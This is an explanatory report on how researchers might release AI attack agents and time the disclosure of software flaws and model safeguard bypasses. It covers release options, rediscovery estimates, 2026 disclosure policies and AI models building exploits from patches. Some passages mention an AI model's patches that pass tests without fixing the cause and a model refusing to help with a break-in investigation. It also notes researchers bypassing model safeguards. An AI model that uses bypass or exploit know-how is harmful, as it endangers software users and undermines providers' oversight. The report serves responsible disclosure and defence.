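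The systems from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show that published code may be of little use to anyone. DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025. Each of the seven finalists built a system that finds flaws in source code, proves each flaw with an input that triggers it, and writes a patch. Attackers could also use the flaws these systems find, although the systems don't break into networks. All seven teams published their code after the competition.

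More than six months later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams. The code depended on cloud infrastructure that the competition had since shut down. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, and the researchers couldn't separate the useful parts of any system from the rest. Four of the seven teams had added a version or a guide for running their system locally.

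Chin and colleagues, some of whom helped build Atlantis, created OSS-CRS, a framework that runs such systems without the competition's cloud. They moved Atlantis onto it and found 10 previously unknown bugs in 8 open-source projects. The USENIX (2026) workshop programme shows that they had added components from every finalist by August, but it lists fewer bugs, with 7 in 6 projects.

The finalists' awkward code mostly delayed the defenders it was meant for. Within about a year, members of the winning team and their colleagues had adapted parts of their own code and the other finalists' code. An author who hopes that messy code will keep attackers away is assuming that nobody else will clean it up. The case for releasing the finalists' systems was stronger than for most attack agents, because each system produces a patch along with the proof of the flaw.

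### One agent and seven ways to release it

To compare the options, suppose a university team has built an agent that breaks into company networks. The team tested it in a closed laboratory, on a practice network of 30 machines, so it harmed nobody. The tests revealed no new vulnerability for a vendor to patch.

With a leading hosted model, the agent takes over the network in nine of ten runs using the new scaffold and in eight using a basic public one. With a small open-weight model, it succeeds in six runs using the new scaffold and in one using the basic one. The new scaffold therefore adds little for people who use the leading model but a lot for people who use a small model that no provider can monitor.

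Three attackers might want the agent. A beginner can install software and follow instructions but can't program. A criminal gang has a programmer who could rebuild the agent from the paper in about a month. A state-backed group could do the same in a week, if it doesn't already have something better. The team will publish its paper regardless, so no option delays the state-backed group by more than a week.

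| Option | What anyone can download | What the team shares more narrowly |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Paper, code, prompts, logs and practice network | Nothing |
| Code without prompts | Paper, code and practice network | Prompts, on request |
| Delayed release | Paper now, everything else in six months | Early copies for security companies |
| Reviewers only | Paper | Everything, with the assigned reviewers |
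| Gated release | Paper | Everything, with approved applicants |
| Hosted access | Paper | Use of the agent on the team's servers |
| Benchmark only | Paper, practice network and scoring code | Nothing |

### Full release, with or without the prompts

A full release stops none of the three attackers. The beginner gains most, because the agent can raise the small model's success from one run in ten to six in ten. The gang saves a month of work. Both can keep their copies and switch to better models later, and the team can't take those copies back. The agent exploits weak passwords and carelessly shared files, so organisations with these problems are the most likely victims. The team could publish detection rules on the same day, which would give defenders some protection against people who use the agent unchanged.

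Full release lets anyone check the results and study the agent, including a student without connections. A small clinic also gets the agent on the same terms as a bank. No other option is as good for reproducibility or fairness, which is a serious reason to prefer full release when an agent adds little to what attackers already have.

Leaving out the prompts stops the beginner only until someone posts replacements. The gang's programmer could probably write new ones within days, and a model could help, as it did in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. Once someone shares a working set, the remaining harms are nearly the same as under full release.

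If a team releases its code without the prompts, other researchers can inspect the code but can't reproduce the success rates exactly. If the team offers the prompts on request, as Fang and colleagues did, access depends on who answers the emails and whom they trust. Withholding the prompts makes most sense when they contain something dangerous in itself, such as a safeguard bypass, or when tests show that the agent fails with ordinary prompts.

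### Delayed release

Delaying an agent's release by six months stops beginners for that whole period, but it stops a gang that can rebuild the agent in a month for only that month. After the six months, all the harms of full release remain. The delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the time, such as security companies studying early copies and learning to detect the agent.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the best-known precedent in AI for staged release. The company published the model in four sizes during 2019, from the smallest in February to the largest in November, and watched for misuse between releases. In August, two students released their own version of the largest model, so OpenAI could not keep a model of that size from the public until its own release.

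A team with an attack agent could release its parts in stages, though it has no smaller versions of the agent to publish first. It might start with the practice network, then give run logs to security companies, and publish the code last. Before each new stage, the team could check for misuse and for copies built by others. If a good copy appears after two months, withholding the code for another four would mostly inconvenience researchers.

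An attack agent can become more dangerous during a delay because new models come out, whereas GPT-2's largest model stayed the same while OpenAI waited. In this example, a small model released five months later might succeed in eight runs instead of six, so the team would have to repeat its tests before publishing the code. A fixed date helps hold the team to its promise, but publishing on that date without new tests would mean relying on an old estimate of the harm.

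Delaying release limits reproducibility only temporarily, though six months is a long time when researchers want to compare agents on current models. It is also unfair to defenders who don't get an early copy. Large security companies are the obvious recipients because they can protect many customers at once, but early access would give some of them an advantage over smaller competitors.

### Reviewers only and gated release

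If only reviewers see the code, the beginner can't get it unless it leaks. The gang can still rebuild the agent in about a month, because the paper explains the design. Reviewers can confirm that the agent works, which makes the paper more trustworthy than one whose code no outsider has seen.

But they confirm it only once. Two years later, nobody outside the team can test the agent with a new model or find out whether an error affected the results. Defenders such as the clinic also can't use the agent to look for their own weak passwords. The remaining harms are the gang's attacks with a rebuilt agent and the break-ins that defenders might have prevented by testing their own systems.

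Gated release lets more people benefit than withholding the code does. The team publishes criteria, checks applicants' identities and reasons, and sends the code to those it approves. This keeps the agent from beginners until the code leaks, which might happen after a week or never. Once it leaks, they can keep it permanently, as criminals did with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. A criminal gang can rebuild the agent or, with less work, apply for it under a false identity.

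The team would gain little protection by sending approved users a compiled program, which people can run but can't easily read, instead of the source code. Happe and colleagues point out that language models can now turn such programs back into source code.

AI companies' verification programmes for security professionals are a useful precedent for checking applicants. People who verify their identity and work can get access to a model that refuses fewer security tasks. The companies can revoke this access because the model stays on their servers, whereas a university team that sends out code can only ask for it back. Checking applicants also takes staff, and the student who handles the requests may graduate before most of them arrive.

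Deciding fairly who gets access is harder. A professor at a well-known university can easily prove a legitimate purpose, while an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. Happe and colleagues warn that gatekeepers could restrict access unfairly. They also note that the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos, so politics can override even the gatekeeper's decision. A team can reduce this unfairness by publishing its criteria, answering applicants within a fixed time and letting those it rejects appeal to someone outside the team.

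Gated release suits this agent fairly well, because the attacker who gains most from the code is the least able to rebuild it. It would make less sense for an agent whose design fits into 91 lines. The remaining risks are that the code leaks, that approved users abuse their access, and that the gang rebuilds the agent itself.

### Hosted access

Under hosted access, people use the agent on the research team's servers and never receive a copy. Happe and colleagues connect this with "structured access", Toby Shevlane's proposal that developers offer dangerous capabilities through interfaces that let them monitor and restrict use. The team can keep logs, limit each user to approved targets and shut the service down. It can also test a new model before connecting it to the agent, which authors can't require of people who have downloaded the code.

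This holds back the beginner for as long as the checks work. The gang can still rebuild the agent from the paper. Some users will also try to get around the checks. Happe and colleagues observe that users have done this at the large model providers, which have far more staff to stop them.

Offering the tool as a hosted service puts the team at greater risk than any other option. If the team lets customers test real networks, it is carrying out the attacks, and if a user falsely claims to own a network, the university breaks into a stranger's computers. The server would also collect passwords and maps of customers' networks, making it an attractive target for attackers. A research group is poorly placed to run such a service, and the costs would continue after its grant ended.

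The team could avoid most of these problems by connecting the hosted agent only to the practice network. Other researchers could then repeat the experiment, try new models and read the logs, but nobody could point the agent at a real company. The main remaining harms would come from someone breaking into the server or the gang rebuilding the agent. The restricted agent wouldn't help a clinic that wants to test its own network, and researchers couldn't change the scaffold or inspect it fully. But it would be nearly as useful as the code for checking the paper's main result.

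Hosted access can be fair if the team accepts users from anywhere, but someone has to pay for the model and the servers. If users pay, wealthier groups can run more tests. If the university pays, it will have to limit the runs and decide who gets them. Rules meant to stop attackers can also block defenders when they most need help, as Hugging Face found when a model refused to help it investigate a break-in.

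### Benchmark only

The team can also withhold the agent but publish the practice network and the code that scores each attempt. Other researchers can then test their own agents on the same task. *PentestEval* (2025) splits penetration testing into six stages and tests models across 12 scenarios. This shows whether an agent fails at, for example, choosing an attack or writing the exploit, which a single success rate would hide. The paper also recognises that releasing artifacts for automated penetration testing carries risks.

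Without the agent, the beginner gains almost nothing from the benchmark until someone else releases a comparable agent. The gang still needs a month to build its own agent, but it now has a free practice network where it can run that agent hundreds of times and keep the changes that work, without alerting a victim. Releasing only the benchmark is therefore safer than releasing the agent, but a realistic benchmark still helps attackers who can build their own.

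Withholding the agent prevents other researchers from checking the claim of nine successes in ten runs. They can show that their own agents do better or worse on the benchmark, but they can't find out why the original one worked. The benchmark also becomes less informative once its solutions enter the training data of new models. It is fair in that everyone gets the same test, but only the original team has the agent, which could be valuable if its members later start a company.

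### What the team should do

Happe and colleagues think authors should withhold a tool if it lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it helps defence. The team's measurements aren't enough to settle that comparison, but they show that the code mainly helps people who use small models. A beginner could also use it immediately.

The team could reasonably publish the paper, the practice network and detection rules, show reviewers everything, and host the agent on the practice network for anyone who wants to check the results. Researchers who need to change the scaffold could apply for the code. The team can relax these limits later, for example if small models start to succeed as often in the basic scaffold, but it could not restore them after a full release.

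If the small model had instead succeeded in five runs with the basic scaffold and six with the new one, the beginner would gain little from the code. Withholding it would still burden researchers and small organisations nearly as much but would prevent few attacks, so the team should publish it.

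## How long should details of a software flaw be held back?

When an attack agent finds a flaw in a real product, the researchers who built it must decide how long to keep the details private, whatever they do with the agent. For most of the past decade, the usual period was 90 days from the report to the vendor. In November 2026, Anthropic and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, announced they would cut this to 30 days for serious flaws, though their timetables and rules differ.

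### What the window has to cover

Ideally, details are held back long enough for the vendor to write a fix, but vendors vary a lot in how long they take. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors, allows 120 days and publishes the dates of each report and release. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,417 of its advisories. For the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team took a median of 36 to 45 days on outside reports in 2026, and 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder.

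Many reports don't lead to a fix. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed 5% to 26% of the flaws that programmes sent them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% for smaller, curated sets. The programmes differed in the age and quality of their reports, so bulk reporting may not be the cause of the lower fix rate.

Users then have to install the fix, and the delay before they do, called the patch gap, can last longer than the disclosure window. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which a patch for client software could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

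The other two quantities are how likely attackers are to find the flaw independently or hear about it before the patch, and how easily they can work it out from the patch afterward. Keeping the details private protects users best when rediscovery is unlikely and patches are hard to interpret.

### The chance that someone else finds it

Suppose other people find a given flaw at a constant rate of r per day. The chance that nobody has found it after t days is e^(−rt), so the chance that somebody has is 1 − e^(−rt). Here is the result for two illustrative rates:

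| Assumed rate of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (5.7% in a year) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| High (50% in 90 days) | 21% | 37% | 50% |

The low rate comes from a 2017 estimate by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The high rate is an assumption that no study has established. Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery by about one percentage point at the low rate, which hardly justifies rushing a vendor, and by 29 points at the high rate.

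Researchers were arguing about how often people independently find the same flaw long before AI could find flaws. In 2005 Eric Rescorla found no clear sign that finding flaws in mature software left fewer to be found. If flaws are that plentiful, two people will seldom find the same one, and publishing it may do more harm than fixing it does good. Andy Ozment responded the same year by counting the flaws that Microsoft had credited to more than one independent finder, and put the rediscovery rate at just under 8%. He and Stuart Schechter later found that years of audits of the operating system OpenBSD were turning up fewer flaws over time, so its supply of flaws did seem to be shrinking.

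Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a higher figure in *Taking Stock* (2017). They studied more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and Android phones, and estimated that people independently rediscovered 15% to 20% within a year. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict Ablon and Bogart's, because the two teams studied different flaws. Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of exploits, whose owners had good reason to keep the ones that others were unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to vendors, in products that attract many researchers.

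Their Android figures also show that the rediscovery rate isn't constant. People had rediscovered 13.9% of the flaws within 60 days and 20% within 90, but only a little over 21% within 120. A constant rate fitted to the first 60 days would predict about 26% by day 120. One likely reason is that researchers stop reporting a flaw once the vendor has fixed it. Another is that people find the easy flaws first.

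AI has probably raised the rate of rediscovery, but nobody has published a good new estimate. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as models improve, without giving a figure. Lbath and colleagues count 10,326 distinct people and organisations credited with finding flaws in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. More finders should mean that more flaws are found more than once. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, within six weeks.

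Laboratory tests of whether AI models can rediscover known flaws have had mixed results. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten cheap models source files containing flaws that AI systems had already found. Repeated scans found more of the flaws, and spreading the scans across different models found more still. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, while 9 of the 11 that no model found were in C. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. Even when given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

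These tests don't give a value for r, because a real attacker must also choose which file to look at, but they suggest that r differs greatly between flaws. Authors could roughly estimate r for their own flaw by running several cheap models on the vulnerable code. If most of the models find the flaw, the authors should assume that attackers can too.

### What a deadline does to the vendor

A shorter window reduces rediscovery only if the vendor fixes the flaw sooner. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by the economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, argues that the vendor will. In their model, the vendor bears only part of the losses that attacks cause its customers, so it typically releases a patch later than would be best for society. A body acting in the public interest can correct this by shortening the window. The paper also shows that a longer window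 doesn't always produce a better patch.

The model shows which way vendors should respond, but the size of the response matters just as much. Suppose a vendor takes 60 days to fix a flaw under a 90-day rule. Under a 30-day rule, it either finishes on day 30 or still takes 60 days. At the high rate in the table, the 90-day rule leaves a 37% chance that someone else will find the flaw before the patch. The 30-day rule lowers this to 21% if the vendor speeds up. If the vendor doesn't, the flaw is public for 30 days before a patch exists.

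Let p be the chance that the vendor meets the shorter deadline. The 30-day rule makes it less likely that an outsider knows of the flaw before the patch if

0.21p + (1 − p) < 0.37

which requires p to be at least 79%. With the low rate, p would have to be 99.5%.

This calculation makes the short deadline look better than it should, because it treats one private rediscovery, perhaps by another honest researcher, as equal to public disclosure. But it leaves out some benefits of publishing early. Users who know about a flaw may be able to switch off the vulnerable feature, and a vendor that misses one deadline may invest in meeting the next. Even so, the high threshold is a reason to set deadlines that most vendors can meet.

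### Exploits from patches and rumours

Attackers used to need considerable skill and time to turn a patch into an exploit. Of 25 flaws that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much faster AI models can do it. They gave 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine to Mythos Preview, which built its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla's fixes had appeared in its public source code a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to users.

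The model also built eight full exploits from 21 Windows patches, without the source code, for an average of about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues point out that a real campaign would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox tests used the engine on its own, which is easier to attack than the whole browser.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) got closer to a real attack in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Their team at the research group Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours. However, the team had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments, and the attacks on recent versions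 also relied on a second flaw that Mozilla didn't yet know about. The team spent a similar amount on Chrome without producing a successful attack.

Sometimes an attacker may not need the patch. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes fixing a flaw in cohttp, a web library he helps maintain. He told an AI agent roughly what kind of flaw to look for, and it produced an exploit in under a minute. When he posted the fix for public comment, his website began receiving probes for that kind of flaw within about ten minutes. Automated scanners send similar probes to websites all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. The agent's success is better evidence that an attacker can work without the patch, though Madhavapeddy had also pointed it at the affected code.

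In an older experiment that supports him, Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of flaws when it had their public descriptions but only 7% without them. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) repeated Madhavapeddy's warning and quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who thinks open-source projects need to replace embargoes, which are agreements among everyone who knows of a flaw to keep it secret until a set date.

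Embargoes also fail when somebody leaks the details. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from an investment firm, describes two critical PHP flaws that leaked in October. Attackers tried them on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official disclosure. The formula for rediscovery leaves out leaks, which become more likely as more people learn of the flaw.

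Public records don't yet show attackers getting faster overall. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their entry in the public catalogue. The median time from entry to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Public exploit code came out later in 2026, a median of five days after entry, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

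Madhavapeddy cites a more alarming figure from Mandiant, which estimates that the average time from patch to first attack has fallen from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to minus seven. Much of that fall came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, since the average was already five days in 2023. A negative average must also include attacks that began before a patch existed, so it doesn't measure how quickly people turn patches into exploits.

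Attackers with a few thousand dollars could do what the experiments demonstrated, though the records show that most weren't doing it yet, or not in ways that CISA's list would capture. A disclosure policy for 2027 has to allow for this capability, because attackers can adopt the method whenever they want.

### The policies of November 2026

Short deadlines date back to at least 2000, when CERT, a clearinghouse that had once waited for vendors to finish their fixes, began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Project Zero later popularised a 90-day deadline. In 2021 it adopted "90 + 30", which gave vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the patch before it published the details.

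By 2026 many people thought the 90-day window was out of date. The security researcher Himanshu Anand argued that it rests on four failed assumptions, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. The first is that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only person who has found it.

Project Zero announced its new policy on 13 November. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) calls it "Full X" because the team will publish each flaw exactly X days after reporting it, fixed or not. Anthropic announced new disclosure windows three days later. They apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027, and reports already open on that date keep their old deadlines.

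| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Window now | 90 days | 90 days |
| Next change | 60 days from 2 February 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest, from 1 January 2027 |
| Later change | 30 days from 3 January 2028 | None announced |
| Wait after a patch | None | 30 days before full technical details (previously 45) |
| Flaws under active attack | Google's separate policy | 7 days |

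Both organisations allow exceptions. Project Zero will publish early if the vendor asks or if the details are already public, and it has occasionally given more time for hardware flaws, such as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Anthropic will negotiate when software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or when a fix means changing a technical standard. The flaw in the Megamos car chip would have needed a similar exception.

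Anthropic's new policy doesn't cover flaws that AI has found and no person has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the company did not say which deadline applies to these flaws. Academic teams whose agents produce long lists of possible flaws will face the same question, and the best answer is to have a person confirm each flaw before reporting it.

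### Severity and the wait after a patch

Anthropic gives vendors less time for serious flaws, while Project Zero gives them the same time regardless of severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is a fair point about accidental discovery, but attackers presumably search hardest for the flaws most useful to them.

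Leaving a flaw unfixed for 90 days is worse if the flaw is serious, but so is publishing it on day 30 when no patch exists. A shorter deadline for serious flaws therefore makes sense if vendors respond by fixing them first. Ratings can also mislead. Microsoft had judged attackers unlikely, or less likely, to exploit 14 of the 21 Windows flaws that Xiao and colleagues tested, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14.

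The two policies may differ less than they seem. Project Zero says it reports only flaws of substantial severity, so most of its findings would probably get Anthropic's shorter window. A single window is also easier to automate, which matters to a team that now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

The disagreement about waiting after a patch is more important. Project Zero dropped its 30-day wait because attackers can now work out a flaw from the patch almost immediately. Silvanovich thinks the wait gave users "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic shortened its wait but still has one. It gave no separate reason for keeping one, even though its researchers' experiments are some of the best evidence for Project Zero's view.

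There is still a case for a short wait. In each test, Mythos Preview failed to build exploits for more than half of the patches, and each Windows success cost about $2,000. A full explanation is free to read, so publishing it would help attackers who lack the money, the model or the skill. The wait does little against better-equipped attackers, so users should install the patch as quickly as if the details were already public.

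While Project Zero's window is 90 days, its rule also gives users more time to install a patch if the vendor is fast, and less if the vendor is slow. If a vendor fixed a flaw on day 10 under the old policy, the details came out on day 40. Now they come out on day 90, unless the vendor asks for them sooner. But if the vendor finishes on day 85, its users get 5 days to install the patch instead of 30. This rewards speed, as Project Zero intends, but puts the users of slow vendors at greater risk.

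### Objections from vendors and maintainers

Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports most often, and they raised three objections. Shortening the disclosure window immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. Vendors might fix Project Zero's findings before more serious ones from people who set more lenient deadlines. And a vendor that had no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. These objections persuaded Project Zero to shorten the window in stages.

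Anthropic is moving faster, and many fixes for the flaws it reports could be late. By early November, maintainers had fixed 165 (5%) of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them directly, according to Lbath and colleagues. They had fixed 25% of another 1,871 that an outside firm had reviewed. Some of these reports were recent, but others had passed the old 90-day deadline without a fix or publication. Anthropic is giving maintainers another 30 days before it publishes the serious flaws that are overdue.

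Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who can't hire more staff when a large company changes its policy. Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure and promises to include guidance with each report, along with a patch or workaround where possible. It also promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings at once.

AI-written patches may help less than this suggests. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six complex, high-impact flaws. They counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the software behaved, and few of the patches did. Some closed only part of the flaw, and others passed the tests without removing the cause. The sample is small and deliberately hard, but a maintainer still has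 to check each patch, which takes time.

Madhavapeddy complains instead that he has no control over the programs that include his library, whereas Chrome's developers can send an update straight to users. For libraries like his, a deadline that ends when the maintainer releases a patch is a poor guide to when users will be safe.

The evidence supports a window shorter than 90 days for vendors that can deliver updates quickly, as Chrome does. It doesn't yet support publishing everything after 30 days, since the typical vendor in the Zero Day Initiative's records takes three times as long. Project Zero's gradual schedule fits this evidence better than Anthropic's immediate cut, though Anthropic could make up much of the difference by using its exceptions generously.

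### When the flaw is part of a paper

Academic conferences work to a slower calendar. The first review cycle of USENIX Security 2027 took 100 days, and the second will take exactly as long. Suppose a team found a flaw with its agent and reported it to the vendor on 25 August 2026, the day it submitted the paper:

| Event | Date | Days after report |
|---|---|---|
| Details public under a 30-day rule | 24 September 2026 | 30 |
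| Details public under a 60-day rule | 24 October 2026 | 60 |
| Authors begin replying to reviews | 5 November 2026 | 72 |
| Details public under a 90-day rule | 23 November 2026 | 90 |
| Decision on the paper | 3 December 2026 | 100 |
| Final paper due | 14 January 2027 | 142 |
| Symposium opens | 11 August 2027 | 351 |

Even under the old 90-day rule, the flaw becomes public ten days before the team learns whether USENIX has accepted the paper. Under a 30-day rule, the details become public before the reviewers make their first round of rejections on 6 October. The gap is wider if the team reports the flaw when it finds it, as it should, because that may be months before the paper is ready.

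The team can still publish. USENIX lets authors disclose flaws to vendors or the public during review, but asks them to avoid publicity that seems intended to reveal their identity to the reviewers. The team could ask the vendor to leave the researchers' names out of the advisory until the conference decides on the paper, and the paper could describe the flaw without identifying them.

A researcher might instead want to keep the flaw secret until the paper comes out, so that the result looks new. USENIX will hold back an accepted paper until the first day of the symposium if the authors request it. This could be useful when a vendor needs extra time, but it would be a poor default. The chance that someone else finds the flaw within those 351 days is about 5% at the low rediscovery rate used above and 93% at the high rate.

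The team should therefore schedule the flaw's disclosure separately from the paper. It can agree on a date with the vendor when it reports the flaw, publish an advisory on that date, and publish the paper later, on the conference's schedule. If the agent found several flaws, each needs its own date, and the paper can leave out the details of any that the vendor hasn't fixed.

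## Do model updates change the disclosure clock?

Researchers can give a software vendor a deadline because the vendor can fix the flaw. A paper about an attack agent may reveal weaknesses both in the programs the agent attacked and in the AI model it depends on. The model's provider can respond to some of the model's weaknesses, but its fixes work differently from software patches.

### How a provider patches a model

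A provider can train the model further to refuse certain requests, but it then has to test the new version for side effects, such as refusing legitimate work. It can also leave the model unchanged and adjust a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Closing the accounts of people who misuse the model stops those people, but others can still exploit the weakness. As a last resort, the provider can withdraw the model.

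Anthropic uses classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, its model for general use, into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as penetration testing, until it has better ways to limit access to trustworthy people. It allows many low-risk requests and tries to allow all benign ones. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin." Anthropic could widen this margin as soon as someone reports a safeguard bypass, but that would block more requests from defenders.

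Withdrawing a model is the fastest remedy and the most disruptive to legitimate users. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the models returned with extra limits to address the government's security concerns.

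All these changes happen on the provider's servers and reach every customer at once, so there is no patch gap. But it is harder to tell whether a model's fix is complete than a software patch. A software vendor can often find and remove the faulty code, whereas a model has no equivalent line of code, and a fix may only make the harmful response less likely. If a bypass still works 2% of the time after the fix, a provider that tests it 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no failures.

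Providers give similar reasons for treating bypasses differently from other flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. In their policies, Google stated that fully mitigating bypasses "may be completely infeasible", OpenAI described some AI issues as impossible to fix directly, and Meta excluded problems that researchers couldn't reproduce consistently.

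A provider can also undo a fix by changing something else. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology classifiers to allow many more benign requests, because the classifiers had become better at telling benign requests from harmful ones. Such a change doesn't necessarily let harmful requests through, but the provider should repeat the tests from earlier bypass reports with each one. Researchers should record the dates of their tests, since the service may change while the model's name stays the same.

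Later updates and safeguards don't affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and account bans all require control over access. Refusal training stays in the copies, but people who have the weights can often reverse it. If the developer publishes a safer version, people can keep using the old one.

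An open-weight developer therefore has to give defenders time before the release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first. Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough to run some tests, but even Google's fast Chrome team typically takes longer to fix a reported flaw.

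### Four things an attack-agent paper may reveal

One paper can reveal a flaw in a program, a bypass, a model capability and a scaffold's design. Authors can't use one deadline for all four, because different people can act on each.

| What the paper reveals | Who can fix it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a target program | The program's vendor | The end of the software disclosure window |
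| A safeguard bypass | The provider of the hosted model | A date that the authors set with the provider |
| A general capability of the model | Nobody completely, though providers can restrict it on their own services | No date |
| The scaffold's design | Nobody, though defenders can learn to detect the agent | No date |

Authors should still tell the provider about a general capability, such as planning an attack across several machines, because the provider can watch for people using it. But a deadline would make little sense, since the same capability helps legitimate testers and other companies' models may soon have it. No company can issue an update that stops the scaffold's design from working.

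Only the program flaw and, if the model is hosted, the bypass have an owner who can meet a deadline. The developer of an open-weight model can use a report to improve its next version, but waiting for that version doesn't fix the copies already in use.

Authors can go wrong by setting one release date for the whole paper. Publishing everything once the vendor has patched the program may release a bypass that still works, while waiting until the model is "safe" may mean never publishing.

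### What researchers report now

In Happe and Cito's audit, none of the nine papers that used a safeguard bypass reported telling the provider, while researchers on three other papers warned providers about dangerous capabilities. This is nearly the reverse of what the table suggests, because providers may be able to fix a bypass but can only restrict a dangerous capability.

Happe and Cito found safeguard bypasses in the field's two earliest papers, and they think researchers now see these as a by-product of the work rather than a finding. Peer review doesn't seem to have changed this. Authors either used a bypass or chose a model for its weaker safeguards in 23% of the papers from the main index and 21% of the additional preprints.

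Happe and Cito want a common practice for disclosing bypasses that gives providers enough time to respond before a method becomes widely known. Researchers would first need somewhere to send their reports, but Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the companies they studied had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI issues in their policies. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel. Of the 11 policies that mentioned bypasses, only three accepted them as eligible reports.

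### Proposals for a shared reporting system

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and others proposed a broader approach to reporting AI flaws. Their definition of "flaw" went beyond conventional security vulnerabilities, so it could cover a model's unsafe behaviour as well as a weakness in the software around it. Under this definition, a researcher can report a bypass without first deciding whether it counts as a vulnerability.

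The next step was to build a system for handling the reports. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms collected 7 to 53 pieces of information, and only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and were unsure what would happen to a report after they sent it.

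Some flaws affect many companies' models, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. If a researcher tells only one company, the others may remain exposed.

FLARE-AI lets the researcher fill in one form with as few as six required answers. Early on, the researcher states whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, and these answers determine which other questions appear. The system then produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The researcher can keep it or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases.

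This would make a bypass that affects several providers much easier to report. It would also raise the risk of a leak, as with software embargoes. A sensible researcher would send the details only to the affected providers and give a public database just a summary until the disclosure window closes.

Researchers tried early prototypes of FLARE-AI by filing reports on flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They don't propose a disclosure window, and leave policymakers to consider how to balance researchers' incentives against preventing harm.

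### What the main providers promise

Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mentioned AI included a timeline for responding to reports, compared with 31% of those that didn't. But a response can be just an acknowledgement, and the main providers commit to little more than that.

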